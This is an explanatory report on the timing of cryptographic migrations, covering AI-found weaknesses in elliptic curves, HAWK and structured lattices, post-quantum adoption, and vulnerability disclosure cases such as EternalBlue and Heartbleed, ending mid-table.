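Google announced its SHA-1 warnings more than two years before ending support, but the interval for P-256 is a little over three months. Most websites can meet the shorter deadline because their certificates now expire every few months and software renews them automatically. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before March, so most website owners will not notice the change.

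Post-quantum certificates have moved less. In February, Google (2026) planned to finish the third phase of its preparations, a separate list of certificate authorities for the new certificates, in the third quarter of 2027. Its December announcement gave no earlier date. Google can reject a kind of key on its own, but it needs standards bodies, certificate authorities and other browser makers to agree on a new kind of certificate.

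### The same discovery in 2012, 2026 and 2036

The table shows how the stage of the migration would affect the outcome if someone discovered a way to break 256-bit elliptic curves on ordinary computers, and defenders learned of it a year before any attacker could use it. The outcome also depends partly on whether the method breaks RSA, so the table covers both cases. The 2036 column assumes that organisations keep to their current plans.

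| | 2012 | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web key agreement | No replacement | Roll-out | Withdrawal |
| Web certificates | No replacement | Pilots | Late roll-out or withdrawal |
| Keys built into devices | No replacement | Roll-out in some new equipment | Remnant |
| If only 256-bit curves fail | Use RSA, as most websites already did | Use hybrids, RSA or P-384 | Replace the last old devices |
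| If RSA fails too | Gamble on untested methods | Use hybrids for privacy, with no ready answer for web certificates | Replace the last old devices |

In 2012, the narrower attack might have caused little trouble. Most websites still used RSA to set up connections, and nearly all certificates had RSA signatures. Browser makers could have switched off elliptic curves and dropped the few certificate authorities that used them. By 2026, elliptic curves protected most web connections, along with messaging apps and cryptocurrencies. The same attack would have left far more people vulnerable in 2026, even though the migration was much further along.

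If the 2012 attack had also broken RSA, it would have been a disaster, because NIST did not ask for candidate replacements until 2016. Cryptographers knew of a few possible successors, but the oldest needed very large keys, and the rest had been studied much less than RSA. They might have chosen an elegant method with small keys, published in 2011. In July 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a descendant of that method, in about an hour on a single processor core. A hurried choice in 2012 could therefore have led to a second emergency migration.

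In 2026 the answer differs for privacy and identity. A browser that uses hybrid key exchange keeps its new connections private even if elliptic curves and RSA fail, because an attacker must still break ML-KEM. If Cloudflare's traffic continued to switch at its recent pace of about 20 percentage points a year, the remaining 27 per cent would take about 16 months. The exposure would then be about 0.18v if attackers had the method today, and 0.09v if the warning doubled the pace. These figures are probably optimistic, because old phones and servers usually take longest to switch.

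Identity would be much harder to protect if RSA failed too. Browser makers could not withdraw every classical certificate in March 2027, because almost no website would have another kind. They would have to deploy the new certificates within months or let people visit websites without reliable proof of who ran them. For certificates, an attack on both methods in 2026 would have been almost the same as one before the migration.

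By 2036, people using up-to-date browsers should have little to fear from new attacks on their connections. Most of the remaining danger would be in equipment with fixed keys, some of it on sale today. Eavesdroppers could still read old recordings, but another ten years' worth of secrets would have expired.

The comparison favours 2036 only if the migration would have continued without the discovery, and it probably would have. The US government had set deadlines, and Google and Cloudflare were aiming for 2029 because of quantum computers. The situation was more like that of SHA-1 after browser makers had set a cut-off date than that of export ciphers when nobody was working to remove them. A delay until 2036 would have slowed progress at Cloudflare by only about two years.

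### What helped in 2026, and what did not

The main advantage of a warning in 2026 was that defenders had something to install. ML-KEM had been through years of public examination, and browsers already used it on most of their connections to Cloudflare. Many organisations also had budgets and staff for the migration. An organisation with an inventory and a team can reorder its work in a week, while one starting from nothing may need two or three years, on the NCSC's timetable, just to find where it uses cryptography.

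However, people in the middle of a migration have to repair the old system while they install the new one, and both jobs need the same engineers. Certificate authorities will first move customers from P-256 to RSA or P-384, then move them again to post-quantum certificates. DigiCert was better prepared for the first move than Sectigo. Hurst found that 11 of DigiCert's 64 elliptic-curve issuing certificates used P-256, compared with 248 of Sectigo's 278. All nine of Google's used P-256, so it had no larger-curve alternative ready.

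Engineers kept the elliptic-curve half of hybrids as a backup in case someone found a flaw in the new mathematics. If 256-bit curves are now weak, most hybrid connections have lost that backup and depend on ML-KEM alone, just as more people are coming to rely on it. They are still much safer than connections that use only elliptic curves.

Smaller organisations may have gained little. Otto quotes Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, who expects operators of critical infrastructure and others with little money or few staff to struggle most. Keyfactor benefits from alarm because it sells tools for managing certificates, but sector comparisons support his view. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* cites Goldberg, who works at Cloudflare, as reporting that governments, banks and telecommunications companies had made more progress than other sectors. This is partly good news,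 because those sectors hold many of the most valuable secrets. But a small water company may have to compete with them for scarce specialists during 2027.

Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments, is a more extreme case because nobody can order its users to migrate. Hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address, according to a report that Tsai quotes. People who have lost their keys cannot do the same, so their coins will stay where they are whatever deadline anyone sets.

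The secrecy also made it harder to choose a defense. For example, a manufacturer's machines might check updates with a P-256 key. If Valsorda is right, switching to RSA would protect the machines for now. If Prince's broader warning is literally true, the money would be better spent on hardware that can check post-quantum signatures, even if it takes longer to arrive. The manufacturer has to choose without knowing who is right, and a mistake could last for the machines' whole working life.

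On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli falsely claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can. Such a proof would have implied that ordinary computers can break RSA, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to publicly deny the claim.

Companies could not act on the findings and keep them completely secret. Google had to tell certificate authorities which keys it would reject, and any attacker who was paying attention could infer from this which curve to study. Companies may sometimes be able to prove that they have an attack without revealing how it works. In spring 2026 Google's quantum researchers withheld the design of their improved attack but published a mathematical proof that they had one of the stated size. AI companies could perhaps do something similar by solving a puzzle set by outsiders, although even that would reveal which system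 they could break.

### What nobody can measure yet

The word "weakness" covers a wide range of severity. If the new method reduced the work of breaking P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would be alarmed, but no attacker could carry out that much computation. At 2⁶⁵ steps, a company with a large data centre could probably break a key. The agencies' assurance that there is no immediate and widespread threat rules out a cheap attack that criminals could use, but not an expensive one that a government could use against a few targets.

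The length of the head start is also unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests a third group with similar models could find them too. An intelligence agency may already have done so. Outsiders don't know when the companies made their discoveries, so they cannot tell how long the US government had the information before it warned everyone else.

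Adoption statistics mainly cover the public web, where Cloudflare and Mozilla can count connections. Nobody publishes comparable figures for factory equipment, company networks or the keys that devices use to check their software, even though these take the longest to replace.

It is too early to say how much the findings will speed up the migration, since most of the changes so far are announcements. Chrome's cut-off on 15 March will be an early test, and Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of that month. Even if both happen on time, it will be hard to separate the effect of the AI findings from that of the quantum estimates, because the same companies were responding to both within a single year.

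## When the capability breaks the replacement

Some of the AI results of 2026 concerned post-quantum methods instead of the old ones. For these, timing has the opposite effect, and a later attack does more harm.

Take the ten-year migration again, with nobody using hybrids. Suppose an attack breaks the replacement in year T. Nobody else adopts it after that, and those who already have it take four years, at a steady pace, to move to something else. The vulnerable share starts at m(T) and falls in a straight line to zero, so the exposure is:

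E(T) = ½ × 4 × m(T) × v = 2v × m(T)

| Attack arrives in | Exposure if it breaks the old system | Exposure if it breaks the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 5v | 0 |
| Year 3 | 2.45v | 0.6v |
| Year 5 | 1.25v | 1v |
| Year 10 | 0 | 2v |

An attack on the old system does more damage than an attack on the replacement until shortly after the migration's halfway point, when the order reverses. Each year of delay in breaking the replacement adds 0.2v to the damage, until the migration ends.

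The four-year repair is realistic if choosing and building a successor takes most of the time, since that takes about as long for a few users as for many. If installation is the bottleneck instead, and engineers can convert a quarter of all systems each year, a small group of early adopters finishes sooner. The exposure is then only 0.18v in year 3, but still 2v in year 10.

When an eavesdropper records traffic, a later break in the new key agreement exposes more of it. Suppose everything must stay secret for ten years and the eavesdropper stores all of it. A break in year 3 exposes about one year's worth of traffic, including messages sent during the repair. A break in year 10 exposes seven years' worth, and a break in year 20 exposes twelve.

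The formula leaves out one harm from an early attack on the replacement. In year 3, 70 per cent of systems still use the old method, and their owners can no longer rely on the replacement they were going to install. If someone breaks the old method while these owners wait for another replacement, the delay will have left their systems exposed. This harm is smallest before standardisation, when a standards body can drop a weak candidate and carry on with the others.

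An early discovery also helps only if the discoverer discloses it. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a candidate has a reason to keep the flaw secret until the whole world has adopted the candidate.

### Candidates that failed before anyone relied on them

In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to recover a key for the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was one of three signature schemes in the final round of NIST's competition. NIST did not select it, and no ordinary user had to change anything.

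SIKE came closer to causing harm. NIST had kept it for a further round of study only weeks before researchers broke it in July 2022. Google and Cloudflare had also tested it in 2019 on a fraction of Chrome's connections. They paired it with Curve25519 in a hybrid, so breaking SIKE alone did not expose that traffic.

An AI model found the flaw in HAWK, a lattice signature scheme with compact keys and fast signing. According to the conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a lattice scheme NIST had already chosen. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that reached the third round of NIST's contest for additional signatures in May 2026. By then experts had reviewed it for two years.

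A HAWK public key describes a simple square grid that the owner has disguised with a secret change of coordinates. Anyone who can undo the disguise can forge the owner's signature. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a suitable extra symmetry of the grid (a way to move it onto itself) could work in half as many dimensions. The work needed for an attack grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this would halve HAWK's security in bits. But nobody had found a symmetry that worked against the current version of HAWK.

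Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave project management advice. One of the model's agents had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July.

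| Version | Steps to break it before | Steps afterwards | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 8 × 10³¹ times |

HAWK-256 is a deliberately small version that the designers offered as a target. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis describe recovering two of its keys, each within a few hours on a single server. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but the researchers' figures for the work required are proven upper limits. The rougher methods that HAWK's designers had used for their own estimates put the work of breaking HAWK-512 at about 2⁸¹, which leaves a much smaller margin against further improvements in the attack.

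The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have kept it in contention with bigger keys, since HAWK-1024 is still harder to break after the attack than HAWK-512 had seemed before it. But small size was much of HAWK's appeal, and they concluded that doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive. The withdrawal left NIST with eight candidates.

HAWK's weakness would probably have come out soon anyway. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to help attack the scheme by a different mathematical route. If both teams had started five years later, and web certificates had been using HAWK by then, the same mathematics would have forced another migration.

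### An attack on the standards themselves

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a result about the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, more than two years after NIST standardised them. By then ML-KEM was in wide use. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the software that supports it.

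Both standards use structured lattices. The description of an unstructured lattice is a large table of unrelated numbers. In a structured lattice, a fixed rule generates much of the table from a small part of it, so the key can be far smaller. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, has a public key of 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength, has one of about 9,600 bytes. But the structure may also help an attacker.

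Anthropic's algorithm uses this regularity to solve certain structured-lattice problems on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time. The work in a polynomial algorithm grows like a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n³, while in an exponential one it grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n increases by one. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between, with the work growing like n raised to a power that rises only as fast as the logarithm of n.

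| Size n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Cryptographers normally want every attack on a method to take exponential time, so that a modest increase in key size makes an attack much harder. A quasi-polynomial attack weakens this defence for very large keys.

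It may still be useless against the keys people have. The table assumes the simplest possible formula, but a real algorithm can have a large constant in the exponent. For example, a constant of 16 would turn the 2⁶⁴ in the first row into 2¹⁰²⁴. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, used AI models to optimise Anthropic's attack and estimate its cost. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An attacker would do better to guess the 256-bit shared key that ML-KEM produces, which takes at most 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

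The attack's advantage appears as n, the size of each structured block in the lattice, becomes very large. The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards instead keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more blocks, which makes Anthropic's attack even slower.

Cryptographers had reason to be careful with claims of this kind. In April 2024 a paper appeared to show a fast quantum attack on a central lattice problem. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, recorded that two people independently found a bug in its ninth step, which the author could not fix. The original claim had not surprised Schneier, because he thought lattice methods had been studied too little for anyone to be confident in them. In May 2026 another paper claimed to break ML-KEM, but *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that the quantity it attacked was unrelated to the secret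 key. Computers have checked Anthropic's proofs step by step, so the new result is unlikely to fail in the same way.

The result affected confidence in the two standards more than their security. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind them over the long run, but still ranked them among the strongest public-key methods. Anthropic had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice methods with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattices with quantum computers. Its three other papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

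CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. It recommended continuing the migration and choosing the highest security level each application can support. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how capable AI tools had become.

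A practical attack at this stage, with 73 per cent of Cloudflare's human connections using post-quantum key agreement, would have created an exposure of about 1.5v if those connections had relied on ML-KEM alone. In early 2022, when ML-KEM's predecessor was only a candidate, the exposure would have been close to zero.

### What hybrids protect against

Hybrids reduce this exposure, usually with little overhead. The most common hybrid on the web combines Curve25519 with a medium-sized version of ML-KEM. The curve adds 32 bytes to the roughly 1,100 that ML-KEM needs in each direction, an increase of about 3 per cent, and takes very little computing time.

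Software mistakes, as well as new mathematics, are a reason to keep the old half. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), by Daniel Bernstein, points out that the reference software for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches. Each dealt with a timing attack, in which someone learns about the key by measuring how long the software takes to run. Such mistakes are common in new code, and a hybrid limits the damage they can do.

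Bernstein also describes how estimates of lattice security have gradually fallen. In 2010 researchers thought that breaking a lattice scheme with 256 dimensions would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Attacks have since improved in many small steps, nobody believes that estimate now, and FrodoKEM's designers chose much larger dimensions. Papers in October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each claimed to reduce the work of an attack by a few more bits.

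Bernstein designed Curve25519 and worked on rivals to ML-KEM, so he is not neutral, but his argument is sound as long as the old half adds little overhead and remains hard to break. His opponents wanted the internet's standards body to approve ML-KEM on its own for TLS. They argued that no known attack exploits ML-KEM's structure to outperform attacks on general lattices. Bernstein replied that the attack in the February paper does, if only by a few bits, and that planning only for known attacks is a mistake.

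Hybrids of old and new methods have drawbacks. Engineers must write and test both methods and a safe way to combine them, and small devices may not have room for both. Britain's NCSC regards hybrids as an interim measure, because users will eventually have to migrate again to remove the old method.

The more serious limitation is that an elliptic curve protects only against attacks that run on ordinary computers, such as those on SIKE and HAWK. A better version of Anthropic's algorithm would need a large quantum computer, which could also break the elliptic curve. The undisclosed weaknesses in deployed cryptography may make the curve less useful even against ordinary computers. Combining two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics would help in both cases. CIRG encourages hybrids with "different mathematical foundations", which could include such pairs, but these pairs need more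 data than today's web hybrids.

### Agility and a wider choice of standards

Cryptographic agility shortens the repair. If organisations could switch away from a broken replacement in one year instead of four, the loss from an attack in year 10 would be 0.5v instead of 2v. Unlike a hybrid, agility does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and it helps only after defenders learn of the attack.

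Developers have to pay for agility before they know whether they will need it. They have to separate the cryptography from the rest of the product, leave room for larger keys, and test switches that may never happen. Each extra method a system accepts also gives attackers another option for a downgrade attack, so agile systems need a reliable way to turn methods off.

Organisations that can switch quickly may also be tempted to switch when they shouldn't. Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised those already using the lattice standards to do nothing for the moment. He thought a hurried change of keys or methods was more likely to expose data than Anthropic's attack was.

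Agility also helps little if there is nothing to switch to. In the model, if ML-KEM failed in year 10 and users had to wait two years for another standard before starting the four-year repair, exposure would double from 2v to 4v.

The two main standards belong to the same mathematical family, and in December 2026 HQC, the backup for ML-KEM in key agreement, was still unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) pointed out. HQC hides messages with error-correcting codes, which also let a phone recover data from a noisy signal. SecurityWeek reported that NIST expected to finish the standard in 2027. At the lowest security level, HQC sends roughly four times as much data as ML-KEM.

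Signatures were in a better position in principle, because a failure of lattices would not affect the hash-based standard, SLH-DSA. But its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA's, and fewer vendors have built it. Regenscheid (2026) counted 91 validated implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA in March, so about five out of six depended on lattices. These figures count products, not users, so the share of users who depended on lattices could be higher or lower.

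Other mathematics is not necessarily safer. Classic McEliece, an older method based on error-correcting codes, has a reputation as a cautious choice, though its public keys are at least 260,000 bytes. Keyfactor describes an August 2026 paper by Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun that gives a quasi-polynomial-time method for distinguishing Classic McEliece public keys from random noise on an ordinary computer. This has no immediate effect on the system's security, but cryptographers had not known of any method that fast. Relying on several kinds of mathematics still makes it less likely that one discovery will break everything at once.

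More standards also need more scrutiny from a limited number of specialists, though AI may help. The search that succeeded against HAWK cost $100,000. At that price, searching all eight remaining signature candidates would cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of the $7.1 billion that the White House expected the federal migration to cost. However, this estimate is based on a single successful search, and an unsuccessful one is hard to interpret unless outsiders know how thorough it was. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

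Checking the results can take longer than finding them. Mythos Preview developed an improved attack on a shortened version of AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not specialists in cryptography, so experts might have been quicker.

### Is doubt about the replacement a reason to wait?

An organisation that has not yet migrated could reasonably wait until the mathematics is more settled, since this might avoid paying for two migrations. HAWK failed after two years of review, Anthropic trusts structured lattices less than it did, and the review group expects better attacks.

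CIRG considered this and recommended going ahead, reasoning that delay prolongs reliance on existing systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. Google estimates that a large enough quantum computer could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Anthropic's attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. An organisation that waits because of a possible future weakness keeps using systems with a known one, and eavesdroppers can record everything it sends in the meantime.

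The comparison covers only known attacks, and someone could find a much better attack on lattices next year. But an organisation that adopts a hybrid, which combines a lattice method such as ML-KEM with the old method, does not have to rely on lattices alone. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2030, the old method will still protect the organisation's messages as well as it would have if the organisation had waited. The organisation would have spent money on a method that failed, though some of the work, such as the inventory of where it uses cryptography, would make the next migration cheaper. Doubt about lattices is therefore a good reason to adopt a hybrid rather than keep using the old method alone.

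Ryan gave more cautious advice on 1 December. He told those who had not yet deployed the lattice standards to watch for guidance, which he expected to take weeks or months. NIST's statement came two days later. A pause of that length does little harm, since a month's delay near the start of the ten-year migration adds less than 0.1v even if an attack on the old method has already arrived. But postponing the whole migration until cryptographers stop finding better attacks could mean waiting indefinitely.

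The objection is strongest for equipment that can never change its method, such as a chip that will check firmware signatures for twenty years. If its maker chooses ML-DSA and someone breaks ML-DSA, the owner has to replace the chip. The maker can avoid that risk by using hash-based signatures, either SLH-DSA or one of the two other methods that NIST approved in 2020 for uses like this. Their larger signatures matter less here than on the web, because a device checks its firmware only occasionally. Waiting for a better method makes sense mainly for devices too small to use any of these, and only if their owners can manage without the devices until then.

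## How much a defender's head start is worth: vulnerability disclosure

Small migrations from unpatched to patched software provide much more evidence of how much a warning helps. In each one, someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately, the program's maintainer writes and publishes a patch, and owners install it one by one.

Until the patch is ready, only the maintainer can make much use of a head start. After that, owners can use the remaining time to install the patch.

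### Coordinated disclosure and fixed deadlines

If a researcher publishes a browser flaw as soon as she finds it, attackers learn of it before anyone has a patch. If she tells only the browser's maker, the maker may do nothing for years, since customers don't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Most researchers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the maker time to write a patch, and then publish. Many also set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the patch is ready.

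Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. If the patch comes out in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, and if not, it publishes at the deadline. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* lets a maker that has nearly finished ask for another 14 days, but allows only seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. Google said in 2020 that makers had fixed 97.7 per cent of the team's reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. Large companies can evidently meet such a deadline, but the figure is a poor guide to small volunteer projects, which produce much of the software that large companies depend on.

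The extra 30 days give owners time to install the patch. A patch protects only the customers who install it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program before and after the change. The economic model in *Network Security* starts from this problem. Withholding the written details slows down less skilled attackers, but more skilled ones can work from the patch itself.

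In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the product and the deadline but does not describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). Many products contain code from other projects, and the makers of those products can now prepare to pass on a fix before it is released. Attackers learn little from the announcement, since they could already assume that any large program has flaws.

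### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a disclosure deadline and a software maker that then decides when to release a patch. Working quickly costs the maker more. Working slowly gives attackers more time to find the flaw, but most of the resulting losses fall on customers, so the maker tends to release the patch later than would be best for everyone. A deadline gives the maker a reason to release it sooner, because the maker will also suffer if the flaw becomes public before customers have a patch.

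The public body should shorten the deadline as long as doing so makes the maker work faster. Beyond a certain point the maker will not speed up, and a shorter deadline only leaves customers with a published flaw and no patch. The best policy is therefore usually between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. In the model, a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch.

Publishing a flaw seems to make the software's maker patch it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that publication made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

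The danger of waiting depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw, and the best-known estimates disagree. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 secret flaws and the working attacks built on them, and estimated that outsiders found and published 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were found by someone else within a year.

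The two studies covered different things. RAND could not count flaws that a second group had found and also kept secret, so its estimate is probably too low. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in programs that many people were testing at once, often with similar tools, so their rate may be too high for obscure software.

Even the higher rate is too low to justify publishing before a patch is ready. Suppose a second finder starts attacking immediately and continues until the patch comes out on day T. If r is the daily chance that a second finder appears, customers can expect about r × T²/2 days of attacks per flaw. Over 90 days, that is about 0.65 days at RAND's rate and 2.5 days at a rate of 20 per cent a year. A researcher who publishes three days before the patch is ready exposes customers to three days of attacks by anyone who reads the announcement. A publication deadline is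 therefore useful mainly because it makes the maker work faster.

Under the formula, halving the time to a patch cuts the expected harm from a second finder to a quarter, because a second finder is half as likely to appear and has half as long to attack.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an attack on Windows file sharing that let someone run code on another computer over a network without a password. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post*, and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen the attack.

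Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen attack, EternalBlue, and within two weeks scans found tens of thousands of computers with a back door from the same leak. On 12 May WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, began encrypting people's files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

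Owners therefore had a head start of 31 days on ordinary criminals and 59 days on WannaCry, but the NSA was at least five years ahead of them. Anyone who had installed the patch by 12 May was safe from EternalBlue. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 per cent of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was free, so few victims lacked an available patch.

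Britain's National Audit Office later found that WannaCry had disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In March and again in April, the health service's technology agency had told trusts to install the patch, but nobody had checked whether they did. Every infected organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support.

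Even a patched computer could be infected by an unpatched one on the same network. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, a more destructive program called NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter networks and then stole passwords to move between machines. One unpatched computer could let it reach hundreds of patched ones. In the exposure model, a company that has patched 99 per cent of its computers is 1 per cent vulnerable, but against NotPetya it could have lost nearly all of them.

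### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt connections. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and ask for the message back. It didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or the website's private key.

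*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) reconstructs how news of the flaw spread. A Google engineer found it on 21 March 2014, and Google fixed its own servers that day. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for other companies, learned of it on 31 March and 4 April respectively. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL's developers released a patch on 7 April, after learning that two groups had found the flaw. Cisco, Juniper and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

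Google therefore had a 17-day head start on the public announcement, while most website owners had none. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign of attacks before the announcement. Attempts began within 24 hours of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

The flaw had been in released software for two years before two groups found it 12 days apart. If second finders appeared at a steady rate of 20 per cent a year, the chance of one arriving within 12 days would be less than 1 per cent. The timing may have been luck, but researchers often become interested in the same code at the same time, so an average rate may greatly understate the risk for a flaw someone has just found.

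The most popular websites patched very quickly. Of the top 100, only five were still vulnerable after 22 hours and none after 48. Among the top million, between 24 and 55 per cent of sites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at the start. The vulnerable share fell to about 11 per cent within two days and 3.1 per cent by 4 June, with very little progress after the first fortnight.

Let v now be the loss per day instead of per year. On those figures, the first two days produced an exposure of at most 1.1v, even if 55 per cent of sites stayed vulnerable throughout. The next 56 days produced at least 1.7v, since the vulnerable share never fell below 3.1 per cent. The slowest few sites therefore added more exposure than all the sites did in the first two days. The financial loss may still have been greater in the first two days, because the most valuable sites patched first.

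Owners were much less likely to complete the second part of the repair, which was replacing the site's certificate and private key. The patch stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a private key could still impersonate the website. Owners patched about 73 per cent of vulnerable servers within a month, but of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10 per cent replaced their certificates in that time. Because 14 per cent of those kept the same private key, which made the new certificate useless, fewer than one site in eleven completed the repair.

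An attacker with a stolen key could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier if the site's encryption lacked forward secrecy. Heartbleed therefore exposed some past traffic, which is unusual for a software flaw.

Starting three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, the researchers contacted the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable servers in two waves, so that they could compare notified operators with those not yet notified. Notified operators patched 47 per cent more often. Newspapers around the world had covered Heartbleed, so many of the others must have heard of it but not realised that their own servers were affected, or not checked.

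### How quickly attackers act

Attackers tried to exploit Heartbleed within a day, but WannaCry came two months after the patch. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. In *M-Trends 2026*, it estimated the average for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

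That average covers only flaws that somebody attacked. A few flaws that attackers found long before the maker did can lower it sharply, so it does not mean a typical flaw is under attack before its patch exists. But for the flaws that matter most, owners now often have no head start. Installing the patch still ends the exposure, and quick installation matters more when attacks have already begun, but owners have not sped up to match. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that Moody's, the ratings agency, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

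### What AI changes

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. On CyberGym, a test in which models look for known flaws in real software, the best models found under 20 per cent of them at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The number of publicly recorded flaws has risen too. Most public records use CVE numbers, which are shared identifiers for individual flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 CVE numbers published in 2026 by 9 November. A few days later Clubic, a French technology site, put the total above 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, attributed most of the increase to AI.

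Attackers have used about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that Clubic reported had barely changed. Nearly all the new discoveries have done no known harm, but if the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers will have used twice as many. The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to work on the most recent flaws.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that many companies would soon have similar models, and that the aim was to secure important software before attackers could use such models. Anthropic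 follows the 90-day disclosure convention, and normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details.

For open-source projects, six outside security firms reproduce each flaw and write a report before Anthropic sends it to the maintainer. Some maintainers have asked to receive reports without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
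|---|---|
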